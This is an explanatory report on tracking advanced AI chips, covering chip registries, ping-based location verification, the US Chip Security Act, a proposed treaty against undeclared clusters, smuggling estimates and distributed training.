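# Tracking advanced AI chips: criticisms and limits

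## How chip tracking works and what the case for it assumes

Chip tracking means recording who holds each advanced AI chip, and where, from the factory to the data center. An AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100 or a chip in Huawei's Ascend series, is a processor built for training and running large AI models. Chips differ in speed, so analysts often count them in H100-equivalents, units of computing capacity equal to one H100. Developers train the largest models on clusters, which are groups of chips connected closely enough to work on one job.

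Governments and researchers are interested in chips because they are the easiest ingredient of AI to count. Anyone who has a trained model can copy the file, and a better training method can spread through a published paper, but a chip is a physical object that only a few companies can design and even fewer factories can make. Supporters of tracking want to use it for two purposes. The first is to catch diversion, which means moving a chip to a place or user that export rules forbid, and in current US debates that mostly means China. The second is to prove that there are no undeclared clusters, which are large groups of connected AI chips that the responsible authority doesn't know about. Much of the argument over tracking goes wrong because people confuse these purposes. A system that catches smugglers well may be nearly useless for proving that nobody has an undeclared cluster.

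### Registry, custody and location

A chip registry is an official record of each chip's identity, current owner and current location. Like a vehicle register, it has one entry per chip, which someone has to update whenever the owner sells, moves or scraps the chip. Custody tracking documents each handover, so that someone is answerable for the chip at every stage. Location verification is any method of checking that a chip is where its owner says it is, from an inspector's visit to a signal sent over a network.

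In an ordinary case, a factory in Taiwan makes a chip for a US designer. A server maker mounts it in a machine with seven others, and a reseller in Singapore buys the machine and sells it to a data center in Malaysia.

| Stage | Chip registry | Custody tracking | Location verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | New entry with the chip's serial number, its owner (the designer) and the factory's address | Release document naming the server maker as recipient | Stock count at the factory |
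| Server maker | New owner and address, plus the number of the server that holds the chip | Signed receipt; the server maker now answers for the chip, even if it fails in testing | Inspection, or a signal while the server is on for testing |
| Reseller | Reseller as owner, warehouse as location | Sale and shipping papers naming the next buyer | Visit to the warehouse; a boxed chip has no power and cannot reply to a signal |
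| Data center | Final owner and building | Delivery receipt, then papers for any repair, resale or scrapping | Inspection, or regular signals once the server is running |

The differences matter most when somebody cheats. Suppose the reseller sends the server to another country and files false delivery papers. The registry still lists the server in Malaysia. The custody file now contains a forged receipt, though investigators can still use it to identify the last company that really had the machine. A location check would reveal that the server never arrived. But location checks need the registry too, because an inspector who counts 4,000 chips in a hall can't tell whether any are missing without a record of how many should be there.

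### Timing a signal

Shao (2026), in the law journal note *Chip Wall*, sorts techniques for locating a chip remotely into three types. Roughly, in asset-reported methods the device reports its own position, in topology-based methods an observer infers the position from the networks the device connects to, and in delay-based methods the observer times a signal. Most of the policy debate concerns delay-based methods, usually called ping-based location verification.

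ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* describes the procedure. (GeoComply sells location checks, so it has a commercial interest in the idea.) A trusted server, whose own position is certain, sends the chip a challenge. The chip signs the challenge with a private key locked inside its hardware and returns it. The signature identifies the chip, and the server's clock limits how far away it can be, because no signal travels faster than light:

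distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

The division by two accounts for the signal's trip to the chip and back. Light travels about 300,000 km per second, or 3,000 km in 10 milliseconds, so a chip whose reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sends the signal can be at most 1,500 km from the server.

Real networks are slower than this. Light travels about a third more slowly in optical fiber than in empty space, cables rarely run straight, routers hold data in queues, and the chip takes a moment to compute its signature. A chip 300 km away could in principle reply in 2 milliseconds, but if its reply takes 12, the formula shows only that it is within 1,800 km. Because delay can only make a chip seem farther away than it is, a fast reply proves that the chip is close. A slow reply does not show where the chip is, since it could come from another continent or from a nearby chip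 behind a congested router.

The bound's usefulness depends on geography. The southern coast of Hainan, a Chinese island, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore. A server in Singapore that gets a signed reply within about 13 milliseconds can therefore rule out Hainan and the Chinese mainland, and that limit leaves enough time for a data center in Malaysia to reply. Hanoi is less than 200 km from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply in little more than a millisecond to rule out China. Replies to several servers can narrow the area, but even a good result identifies only a region, not a building. That is often enough to establish whether a chip is outside China, but not which other chips it is connected to.

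### The Chip Security Act

The leading US proposal, the Chip Security Act, targets diversion. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it in May 2025. The original version would have required location verification within 180 days (Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a revised text by 42 votes to 0 on March 26, 2026 (Ripon Advance, *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*). The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, wanted confidence that exported chips "don't end up in the hands of the Chinese military" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026).

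*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main provisions of the March text. Within one year of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify reliably whether the chip has been illegally diverted to a "destination of concern".

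"Mechanism" sounds like a piece of electronics, but the term is much wider. A later version of the bill, Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, sets out four options:

- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination;
- periodic attestations that all the chips are accounted for, from a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another entity that Commerce considers reliable;
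- ping-based location verification through a trusted server, using secure software or firmware;
- any other method, or mix of methods, that Commerce finds can show "with significant confidence" that no illegal diversion has occurred.

Commerce would choose among them, so the Act could take effect without any chip replying to a ping. Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced, and an owner who knows the inspection date has time to prepare. That seems right, though Commerce could fix this problem by regulation.

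The March text would also require Commerce to issue a rule on reporting within the same year. Under the rule, a report would have to go to Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, the office that enforces export controls, whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of forbidden destinations. Evidence of tampering counts as a failure, and the rule must allow reasonable time for checks and repairs. Reports would therefore be required on much less evidence than proof of diversion. This is sensible given how ping timing works, because a slow reply doesn't prove where a chip is but can still oblige someone to find out.

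Finally, Commerce could keep a chip registry, which would record the location and end user of every exported advanced chip. The Act makes the registry optional. Rehman thinks it should be mandatory, partly because its records could later help verify a treaty.

The June 28 amendment, which Huizenga offered for the House version of the annual defense bill, is less strict than the March text in places. It makes the duty to report an optional part of the reporting rule ("may include") rather than a required one ("includes"). It keeps the one-year deadline but replaces the March standard of verification "to the maximum extent practicable" with one consistent with recommendations that Commerce itself would send to Congress within 210 days. Commerce could waive the requirements, after giving Congress 30 days' notice, if it found among other things that they unduly burdened US competitiveness and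 that foreign chips outside the rules contributed to that burden. The amendment gives Commerce no mandate to demand kill switches, to require physical changes to hardware for location checks, or to apply the rules to chips inside the United States.

As of December 3, Congress had not decided whether any of this would become law. The House passed its fiscal 2027 defense bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). In November the Act was one of three chip bills under consideration for the Senate's version, despite opposition from the Semiconductor Industry Association (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Lawmakers and advocates interviewed by Reuters thought its chances had improved after news that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had a relationship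 with a suspected Chinese intelligence agent (*Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access*, 2026). On December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026, relaying a Politico report). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, told Marketplace that at least a couple of the measures had as much as a 65% chance of passing (*Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?*, 2026). Negotiators expected to release the final text of the defense bill later in December.

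### A treaty against undeclared clusters

Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, propose a very different system in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A treaty led by the United States and China would limit training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The parties would enforce the limit by tracking chips and checking what their owners do with them. Every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, the capacity of two standard H100 servers, would have to be registered.

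The threshold is low because the registry is supposed to show that no cluster large enough to break the agreement exists outside it. The Chip Security Act concerns chips that cross a border or change hands abroad, so it does not need to cover a data center in Texas, a Huawei chip in Shenzhen, or an H100 that has stayed with the same lawful owner in Frankfurt since before the rules began. The registry that Scher and colleagues propose has to include all of these, because any of them could be part of a hidden cluster. It also has to guard against cheating by governments, since the treaty has governments check on one another, while the Act has a government check on companies and smugglers. A government that wanted to hide a cluster could use its own officials, customs service and secrecy laws to do it.

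### Four premises

The case for tracking, in either form, rests on four premises:

1. Nearly all the relevant chips enter the record.
2. The record stays true after the chips are sold.
3. Dangerous AI needs more chips than could be missing from the record.
4. Tracking costs less than it is worth.

Catching diversion requires only weak versions of the first three assumptions. An incomplete record still helps, since a smuggler has to account for every chip in it, and a gap in one market does not undermine enforcement in another. Errors are tolerable too, since an audit that discovers a missing server eight months late can still lead to a prosecution and cut off a reseller's supply. Nor does anyone need to know how many chips it takes to build something dangerous. If the aim is to limit a rival's computing capacity, stopping half of the smuggled chips achieves more than stopping a quarter, whatever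 that number is.

Ruling out an undeclared cluster does not come in degrees like this. The first three premises have to hold together, and they amount to an inequality:

chips never recorded + chips moved without notice < chips needed for dangerous AI

The terms on the left are worst cases, because a verifier has to assume that one party might have gathered all the missing chips for one project. Suppose, for illustration, that the world holds 10 million H100-equivalents and that the registry covers 99% of them. That would be a great success against smuggling, but the missing 1% is still 100,000 H100-equivalents, and a verifier could not use the registry to rule out that they all belong to a single undeclared cluster. The risk depends on the absolute number of missing chips, so if the world's stock grows tenfold, the same 99% coverage leaves ten times as many unaccounted for.

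Keeping the record accurate also becomes harder. A chip can stay in the right country with the right owner and still be connected to an undeclared cluster and put to a different use. A ping that places it within 1,500 km of a server would not detect that change. An annual audit might also miss it, because a training run can start and finish within months and the chips could be back in place by the time of the audit.

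The right-hand side of the inequality is the least certain part, and it is a claim about AI more than about chips. If algorithmic efficiency improves, meaning that developers get more capability from the same amount of compute, dangerous AI will require fewer chips. If developers can train one model across several separate sites, clusters below the registration threshold will also begin to count. A registry that was complete enough when the treaty came into force could therefore become inadequate even if no one hides another chip.

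The premise about cost differs between the two goals because a worldwide registry would have both higher costs and larger potential benefits than export enforcement. Tracking chips for export enforcement is fairly inexpensive, and the 2025 version of the Act raised the possibility that better detection of smuggling might allow looser export controls and larger shipments to friendly countries. A worldwide registry with intrusive inspections would cost far more money and require much more loss of secrecy. Its supporters accept this because they think the alternative could be a catastrophe. But the registry can give the parties the assurance they signed the treaty for only if the missing chips are too few to build a dangerous system. If there are enough, the registry may still deter some cheating and make hidden projects more expensive, but it can't provide that assurance.

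## Chips missing from the registry and the limits of location checks

The case for tracking assumes that nearly all the relevant chips are in the registry. Four groups can be missing, and only one of them, smuggled chips, requires someone to break the registry's rules. The largest group is the installed base, meaning the chips already sold and in use when a tracking rule begins. The other two are older or weaker chips that fall below the legal definition and chips that companies such as Huawei make outside the registry's reach.

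### The installed base

Sales of AI chips are growing so fast that chips sold before a registry opens soon make up a small share of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power sold per quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. If the world's total grows at the same rate, nobody retires a chip, and the registry records only new sales, the earlier chips make up 1 ÷ 2.5 = 40% of the total after one year and 1 ÷ 2.5² = 16% after two.

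The number of unrecorded chips doesn't fall, though. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of smuggling, 660,000 H100-equivalents were roughly 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, which implies a total of about 22 million. A registry that opened then would still lack those 22 million two years later. Its staff would also have had to enter new sales of 33 million H100-equivalents in the first year and more than 82 million in the second. If they recorded 99% of those sales, they would miss 330,000 in the first year and 825,000 in the second.

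This matters little for export enforcement, since smugglers mostly want the newest chips, but a treaty registry would have to enroll the old ones retroactively. That is at least partly feasible because large cloud companies know what they own, Nvidia has its sales records, and a government can order both to report. But such an order works on owners who are willing to comply, and verifiers worry most about chips whose owners don't want to disclose them.

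### How many chips smugglers have moved

In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Tavenner (2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Tavenner doesn't name the source, but it is probably Epoch AI, whose central estimate for those years is 466,000 chips. Because many of these chips were recent models, they amount to about 660,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly a third of China's AI computing capacity.

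Epoch AI reached this number by combining two estimates, one from exports and one from sales inside China. For the first, its researchers added up public allegations of chips leaving legitimate supply chains, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. They lowered that total to account for false or overstated claims, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. For the second, they multiplied the number of gray-market vendors by the volume each one sells. Journalists can count these vendors because reselling the chips is legal inside China, so vendors advertise. After adding an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports, the researchers got a median of about 700,000.

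Both halves depend on guesses. The most important is the share of smuggling that is detected, which Epoch AI puts at 25%, with a 90% range of 10% to 80%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Before any other correction, 300,000 alleged H100-equivalents would mean a true total of 375,000 if investigators detect 80% of smuggling, and 3 million if they detect 10%. Two cases also make up nearly nine tenths of Epoch AI's list of diverted chips. One is the US prosecution of employees of the server maker Supermicro, whom the Justice Department accuses of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. The other comes from press reports about Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. If the Megaspeed allegations were wrong, the documented total would fall by about two fifths.

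There are two other public models. One, by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, covers 2024. The other, by Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk, extends their work to 2025. The table gives Epoch AI's comparison of the three models, with 90% ranges in parentheses.

| Model | Years | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
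| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The agreement between the three estimates is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI used the CNAS assumptions about vendors for the Chinese half of its model, so an error in those assumptions would affect all three.

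C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, counted documented purchases and shipments instead of building a model. Its report, *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. Trade data also showed 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. These amounts are tiny compared with the Supermicro case, and Kondi expects that they understate the true volume because they include only chips mentioned in public documents. They prove that the trade exists and suggest who the buyers are, but they can't show whether the total is closer to 300,000 or 1.6 million.

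When Jensen Huang of Nvidia, the leading seller of advanced AI chips, testified to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, senators repeatedly asked him how many chips had gone to Megaspeed. His testimony didn't settle the question. *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) called his answers "evasive and noncommittal".

These numbers estimate how many chips are already missing, not how many would escape a working tracking system, though critics sometimes treat them as proof that tracking can't work. Smugglers moved those chips when there was no registry, which is partly why the estimates are so wide. With custody tracking, investigators could have answered the senators' question from the custody records.

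The chips already missing are the problem for a treaty. The low and high ends of Epoch AI's estimate differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, while the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would require registration of any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents.

### Weaker chips and Huawei's chips

A registry needs a legal definition of the chips it covers, and some useful chips will always fall just outside it. CSET's *A Growing Yard* lists the three criteria in the Biden administration's export rules: a chip's total performance, its performance density (roughly, performance per unit of chip area), and whether its maker designed or marketed it for data centers. CSET's analysts had to check more than 900 products against these criteria.

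A fixed definition also goes out of date. CNAS (2024) argued that better chips and algorithms reduce the hardware a developer needs for any given dangerous capability, so controls have to keep widening and burden exporters and users more. An old threshold can remain useful for smuggling investigations for years, because China's AI companies want the best chips they can get, but it doesn't work for verifying a treaty, because enough mediocre chips together still provide a lot of computing power.

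Chips made outside the registry's reach are a harder problem, because a better definition won't add them to it. Huawei allegedly used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes most of the world's advanced chips, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. That is over four times Epoch AI's central estimate of the number of smuggled chips, though the chips differ in speed. The case is also a problem for tracking in general, because supporters expect the record to be most reliable at the factory. A registry entry naming a front company as the first owner would have been wrong from the start.

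China also makes its own chips and intends to make more. In January 2026 the US government cleared the way for sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a faster version of the H100, partly to keep Chinese companies dependent on American designs. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, see no sign that the policy is altering China's push for its own AI hardware. Chinese-made chips don't weaken a US system for catching diversion, because using them in China isn't diversion. But under a treaty, the Chinese government would have to supply a large part of the registry itself, even though it is one of the governments the registry is supposed to check.

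### Which location checks work

The second premise is that the record stays correct after the chips are sold. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, examines which location checks could keep it correct. As Feldgoise explained to Tavenner, the study covers five kinds of check: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools, and geolocation (including satellite positioning and pings). It assesses whether each is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

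Only physical inspections and ping-based location verification met all four criteria. The other methods fell short on security, and some also fell short on accuracy or verifiability. The Chip Security Act would let Commerce accept periodic attestations from companies, but an attestation based on a company's own inventory software would have the same weaknesses that led CSET to reject such tools.

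CSET then compared the two remaining methods, pings and physical inspections. It simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated, for each one, what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections in every scenario. CSET concludes that the best approach would probably be a ping system with a small number of inspections.

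The result is useful, but the 10 million scenarios only vary the inputs to one model, so a mistake in the model's structure would affect all of them. "Diverted chips per dollar" is also a measure made for export enforcement. A treaty verifier would care more about how many chips a method misses, and the cheaper method could easily miss more.

Feldgoise himself says that pings have serious limitations. Mark Dalton, a critic of the Act, describes several in R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), drawing on the CSET study. A chip needs a secure area to sign its reply, and some export-controlled chips don't have one. Software is the cheapest and least secure way to add the signing function. Hardware is the most secure, but it can't help with chips already in use. CSET recommends firmware, the low-level code that runs a device, as a compromise. Dalton thinks CSET chose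 it only because it is the least bad option.

If every new chip came with hardware for location checks, those chips would make up 60% of the world's stock after one year and 84% after two. That would be good coverage for an export regime, but none of the chips already installed could reply to a check. The system would also need between 39 and 500 trusted servers worldwide, and its timing measurements would still be too coarse to locate chips reliably near some borders.

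A ping-based location check also depends on knowing which chip answered. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access might extract a chip's secret key. They propose identifying each chip by its hardware characteristics instead, a method that was up to 100% accurate in small-scale tests.

### What a silent chip proves

A chip that doesn't reply to a ping may be in China, but it may also be in a warehouse, broken, switched off for maintenance or behind a failed network connection. Avellar (2026) points out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that pings give little information while chips are being shipped or stored. Chips can be diverted at each sale along the way, and until somebody switches them on, tracking them depends on custody documents.

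A chip's failure to reply to location checks is still evidence that it may have been diverted. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country's buyers have imported 1 million chips, that smugglers have diverted 20,000 of them, and that all of the diverted chips are silent. If 5% of the remaining chips are silent for innocent reasons, that adds 49,000. Of the 69,000 silent chips, 29% have then been diverted, compared with 2% of all chips. A 29% chance is too low to convict anyone, but it is very useful to an inspector choosing where to go. Inspectors can also look for patterns in which chips go silent. A thousand chips that stop replying together at one reseller's customer are a stronger reason for an early visit than a thousand single failures spread across a thousand buildings.

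For the treaty, the same 69,000 chips are a liability, since all of them count as missing until somebody finds them.

### Who is using the chip

Even a perfect location check can't show who is using a chip or for what, which is often what matters most. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a processor in a Singapore server, which could be running cloud services for a US company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. A customer in Shanghai can also rent computing power in Malaysia without moving any hardware, and Epoch AI's smuggling estimates exclude such rentals.

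Megaspeed's case shows that a correct record can be very misleading. According to McGuire, who draws on *New York Times* reporting, the company became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, four days after its ownership passed to a newly incorporated Singapore entity. Three weeks before the ownership change, Commerce had tightened its rules to block chip sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Megaspeed had no customers at the time and almost no money, but it soon secured the Chinese company Alibaba as its main customer and bought billions of dollars' worth of chips. Sellers shipped them without a license because Megaspeed was Singaporean on paper.

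Some of those chips may have gone missing. Bloomberg, as quoted by Epoch AI, reported that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors and that Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Combining a registry with a stock count is a good way to expose such a gap. But for the 86,000 that Nvidia found, the registry would have accurately shown a Singaporean owner and a permitted location.

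US rules have begun to address this. In November, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule meant to stop buyers from avoiding shipment restrictions by renting chips abroad (BIS, 2026). Since November 19, exporters have needed a license if they know their chips will go to a data center providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of chip speed. That is roughly 760 H100s, and linked data centers count together.

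Nobody can enforce such a threshold with pings. Enforcing it requires knowing who the data center's customers are, who owns them and how much capacity each one rents, and only the operator has most of that information. Avellar recommends automated checks of corporate ownership, which can expose a front company before a sale but can't monitor what happens afterward. The problem is worse for a treaty, because inspectors would have to examine what registered chips are doing.

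### Whether BIS can follow up the leads

Leads are useful only if somebody investigates them, and BIS is a small office for that work. It has a small budget and outdated technology, in Avellar's assessment, and the $450 million that the Trump administration has requested for fiscal 2027 would not fully make up the shortfall. The chips in the Supermicro case alone were allegedly worth more than five times that amount. CNAS (2025) calculated that smugglers' likely profits from three reported cases were more than double BIS's annual budget for enforcing export controls.

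Congress has since raised the agency's fiscal 2026 budget by 23% and set aside several million dollars for semiconductor enforcement, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. But an April 2026 Bloomberg article, summarized in CSET's *Trump’s AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026), examined staff shortages and licensing bottlenecks at BIS. The November rule then added to the workload by requiring licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Avellar suggests that accredited private auditors could do some of the checking, although no accreditation system exists yet.

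A ping system would therefore help BIS only if it sorted its alerts well. BIS can make a few hundred visits a year, so a list of 69,000 silent chips would be useless to it, but knowing the 50 most suspicious customers could be the best intelligence it has.

### Leads and higher costs

Supporters of tracking mostly accept these limits but reply that a system doesn't have to be perfect. Feldgoise told Tavenner that location checks produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, and that preventing it completely would be impossible. He called the amount of smuggling the extra cost would deter "unknowable". Existing tracking is also very weak. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, said in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS had no reliable way to know where chips end up after the initial export.

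The stronger part of this reply is the argument that tracking gives investigators leads. Epoch AI notes that one arrest can expose years of earlier deals, and a custody file would make those deals much easier to trace. The argument that tracking raises smugglers' costs depends on how much it raises them. Epoch AI thinks smuggled chips may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. On $100 million of hardware, that leaves $50 million to $100 million to cover the expense of evading controls, so a check that adds a few million dollars will deter only marginal smugglers. To deter the rest, tracking would have to put them at risk of prosecution or of losing their suppliers, which again depends on BIS.

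The leads that tracking produces are enough to justify using it against diversion, provided that somebody pays for the investigators. They aren't enough for undeclared clusters. A government hiding a cluster isn't trying to make a profit, as smugglers are, and its rivals need to know the maximum number of chips that could be missing, which they can't learn from a list of leads.

Avellar offers a more modest link between the two purposes, in which export enforcement could serve as a trial for methods that a future AI agreement might need. This would test the technology well, but it would be a much weaker test of whether the methods work against a state that is trying to defeat them and controls the buildings, the network and the inspectors' visas.

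## Training across small clusters and with less computing power

The third premise is that dangerous AI needs more chips than could be missing from the record. Critics object that a developer no longer has to put all its chips in one place, and that it needs fewer chips in total. People often confuse these objections, but the two changes have nearly opposite effects on a registry, because spreading a training run over many sites uses more chips while better methods use fewer.

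### Why training normally needs fast links

A language model consists largely of billions of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Usually, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes a different share of the text. In each training step, every group calculates a gradient, a list of how much each parameter should change. The groups then average their gradients and all make the same change, which keeps the copies identical. Because every step ends with this exchange, the chips have to communicate constantly, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains.

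A gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters, so these exchanges involve enormous amounts of data. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long training would take over home internet connections, which typically upload 60 megabits per second. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, a single exchange would take about eight days, and the full run of about 235,000 steps would take some 5,000 years. Links inside a data center are thousands of times faster, which is why developers build large clusters. Kryś and colleagues point out in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) that large clusters also help regulators, because they are easy to detect and few companies own them.

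Researchers at Google DeepMind found a way to communicate much less. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo* (short for distributed low-communication training), let each site train alone for many steps between exchanges:

1. Every site starts from the same shared model.
2. Each site trains its own copy for H steps on its own share of the data.
3. Each site calculates how far its copy has moved from the shared model.
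4. The sites average these differences, update the shared model and begin the next round.

With R sites, the update in its simplest form is:

new shared model = old shared model − α × (1/R) × Σ (old shared model − site's copy)

The factor α sets the size of the update. If α is 1, the new shared model is the average of the sites' copies. DiLoCo also carries over part of the earlier updates, a standard technique called momentum. In a test with eight workers, it performed as well as ordinary training while using 500 times less communication. Later versions also compress what the sites send.

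However, the copies drift apart between exchanges, and averaging them then wastes some of the work. Using experiments from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles et al., 2025), Epoch AI estimated that going from one site to eight reduces performance as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that pattern continued, a run across 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a run at one site, although nobody has tried anything close to that.

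### How far internet training has come

The largest published run of this kind, as of May 2026, produced Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained it over ordinary internet connections on about 1.1 trillion tokens (pieces of words). A standard approximation puts training compute at six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP

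The training run used roughly 1/200 of the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in California's AI safety law, SB 53. At least 70 participants contributed, about 17 at a time on average, and they could join and leave freely. In each round they trained for 20 minutes, then exchanged updates for about 70 seconds, so the chips were computing about 94.5% of the time. Slow connections were therefore not much of an obstacle at this scale.

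The model's performance was unremarkable. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta had trained in a data center in 2023 on nearly twice as much text. It did worse than Llama 2 on some other tests. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fully controlled, since the two models differ in data and training recipe. A model that only matches a three-year-old one is far from the frontier, but the result shows that training over the internet can work for a model of this size.

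Each participant in the training had at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, equivalent to about 18 H100s. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose sets a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, so every participant would have had to register.

Epoch AI estimated in a December 2025 review that the largest models trained over the internet had used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest models of the day, such as xAI's Grok 4. Compute for internet training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier training. If both trends held, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI considers training at frontier scale over the internet technically feasible but doubts that the groups doing it will gather enough chips this decade. A network as powerful as Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could perform about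 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, which is similar to the compute used to train GPT-4.

This forecast is mostly about small companies and volunteers, who have to persuade other people to lend them chips. It is less reassuring about a government that already controls a large stock of chips. Big developers also have a reason to link sites, because few places can supply enough electricity for the largest clusters. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, though it expects companies to build larger single sites first. Each site would still be one of the largest power users in its region and impossible to hide.

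### Finding sites and counting chips

Small sites are the main concern for a treaty. Rahman (2026) modeled distributed training in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* and concluded that a developer using only clusters too small to require registration could pass the compute thresholds in existing laws, at extra cost. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also proposed the treaty, so the criticism comes from a supporter.

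The result is a long extrapolation. Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the AI model, then applied them to models 10 to 300 times larger and up to 250 times as many copies. Covenant-72B provides a check at 72 billion parameters. It did better than several of the assumptions, but it used about a hundredth of the compute of the runs that Rahman expects to be feasible. Rahman also assumes, in the evader's favor, that it has all the high-quality text it needs and can train undetected for up to two years. Rahman regards the general finding as robust but the exact figures as very uncertain above 10²⁶ FLOP.

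A developer can also cross a legal threshold with a weaker model than the threshold implies, because the threshold is a number of operations. In Rahman's simulation, a distributed run of 10²⁶ FLOP produces a model only as good as one that a single, well-planned cluster could train with about a fifth as much computation.

Distributed training weakens methods that look for buildings much more than it weakens those that count chips. Satellite images and electricity records reveal a huge data center but are little help in finding a few racks in an ordinary building. A registry doesn't depend on the chips being together. Because a distributed run is less efficient, it needs more chips in total, and somebody has to acquire each extra chip without leaving a record. Rahman therefore includes a chip registry with location verification among the most effective countermeasures. If enough chips had location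 verification, authorities could find the separate sites, except those that use older chips that can't respond to location checks.

Distributed training weakens the treaty's registry in one way. Clusters below the registry's threshold can train a model together, so a verifier has to count their chips as missing. Registering every chip, regardless of cluster size, would close that gap but would also bring in many small owners.

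### Needing fewer chips in total

The objection from algorithmic efficiency is more serious, because it reduces the number of chips that a registry has to miss before it fails. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this is happening. They used 1,324 test scores to place 179 models on a single scale of capability, then related capability to training compute:

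capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is the capability a developer gains from more compute, and b reflects the quality of the methods. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year and k averaged 0.168. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, each year.

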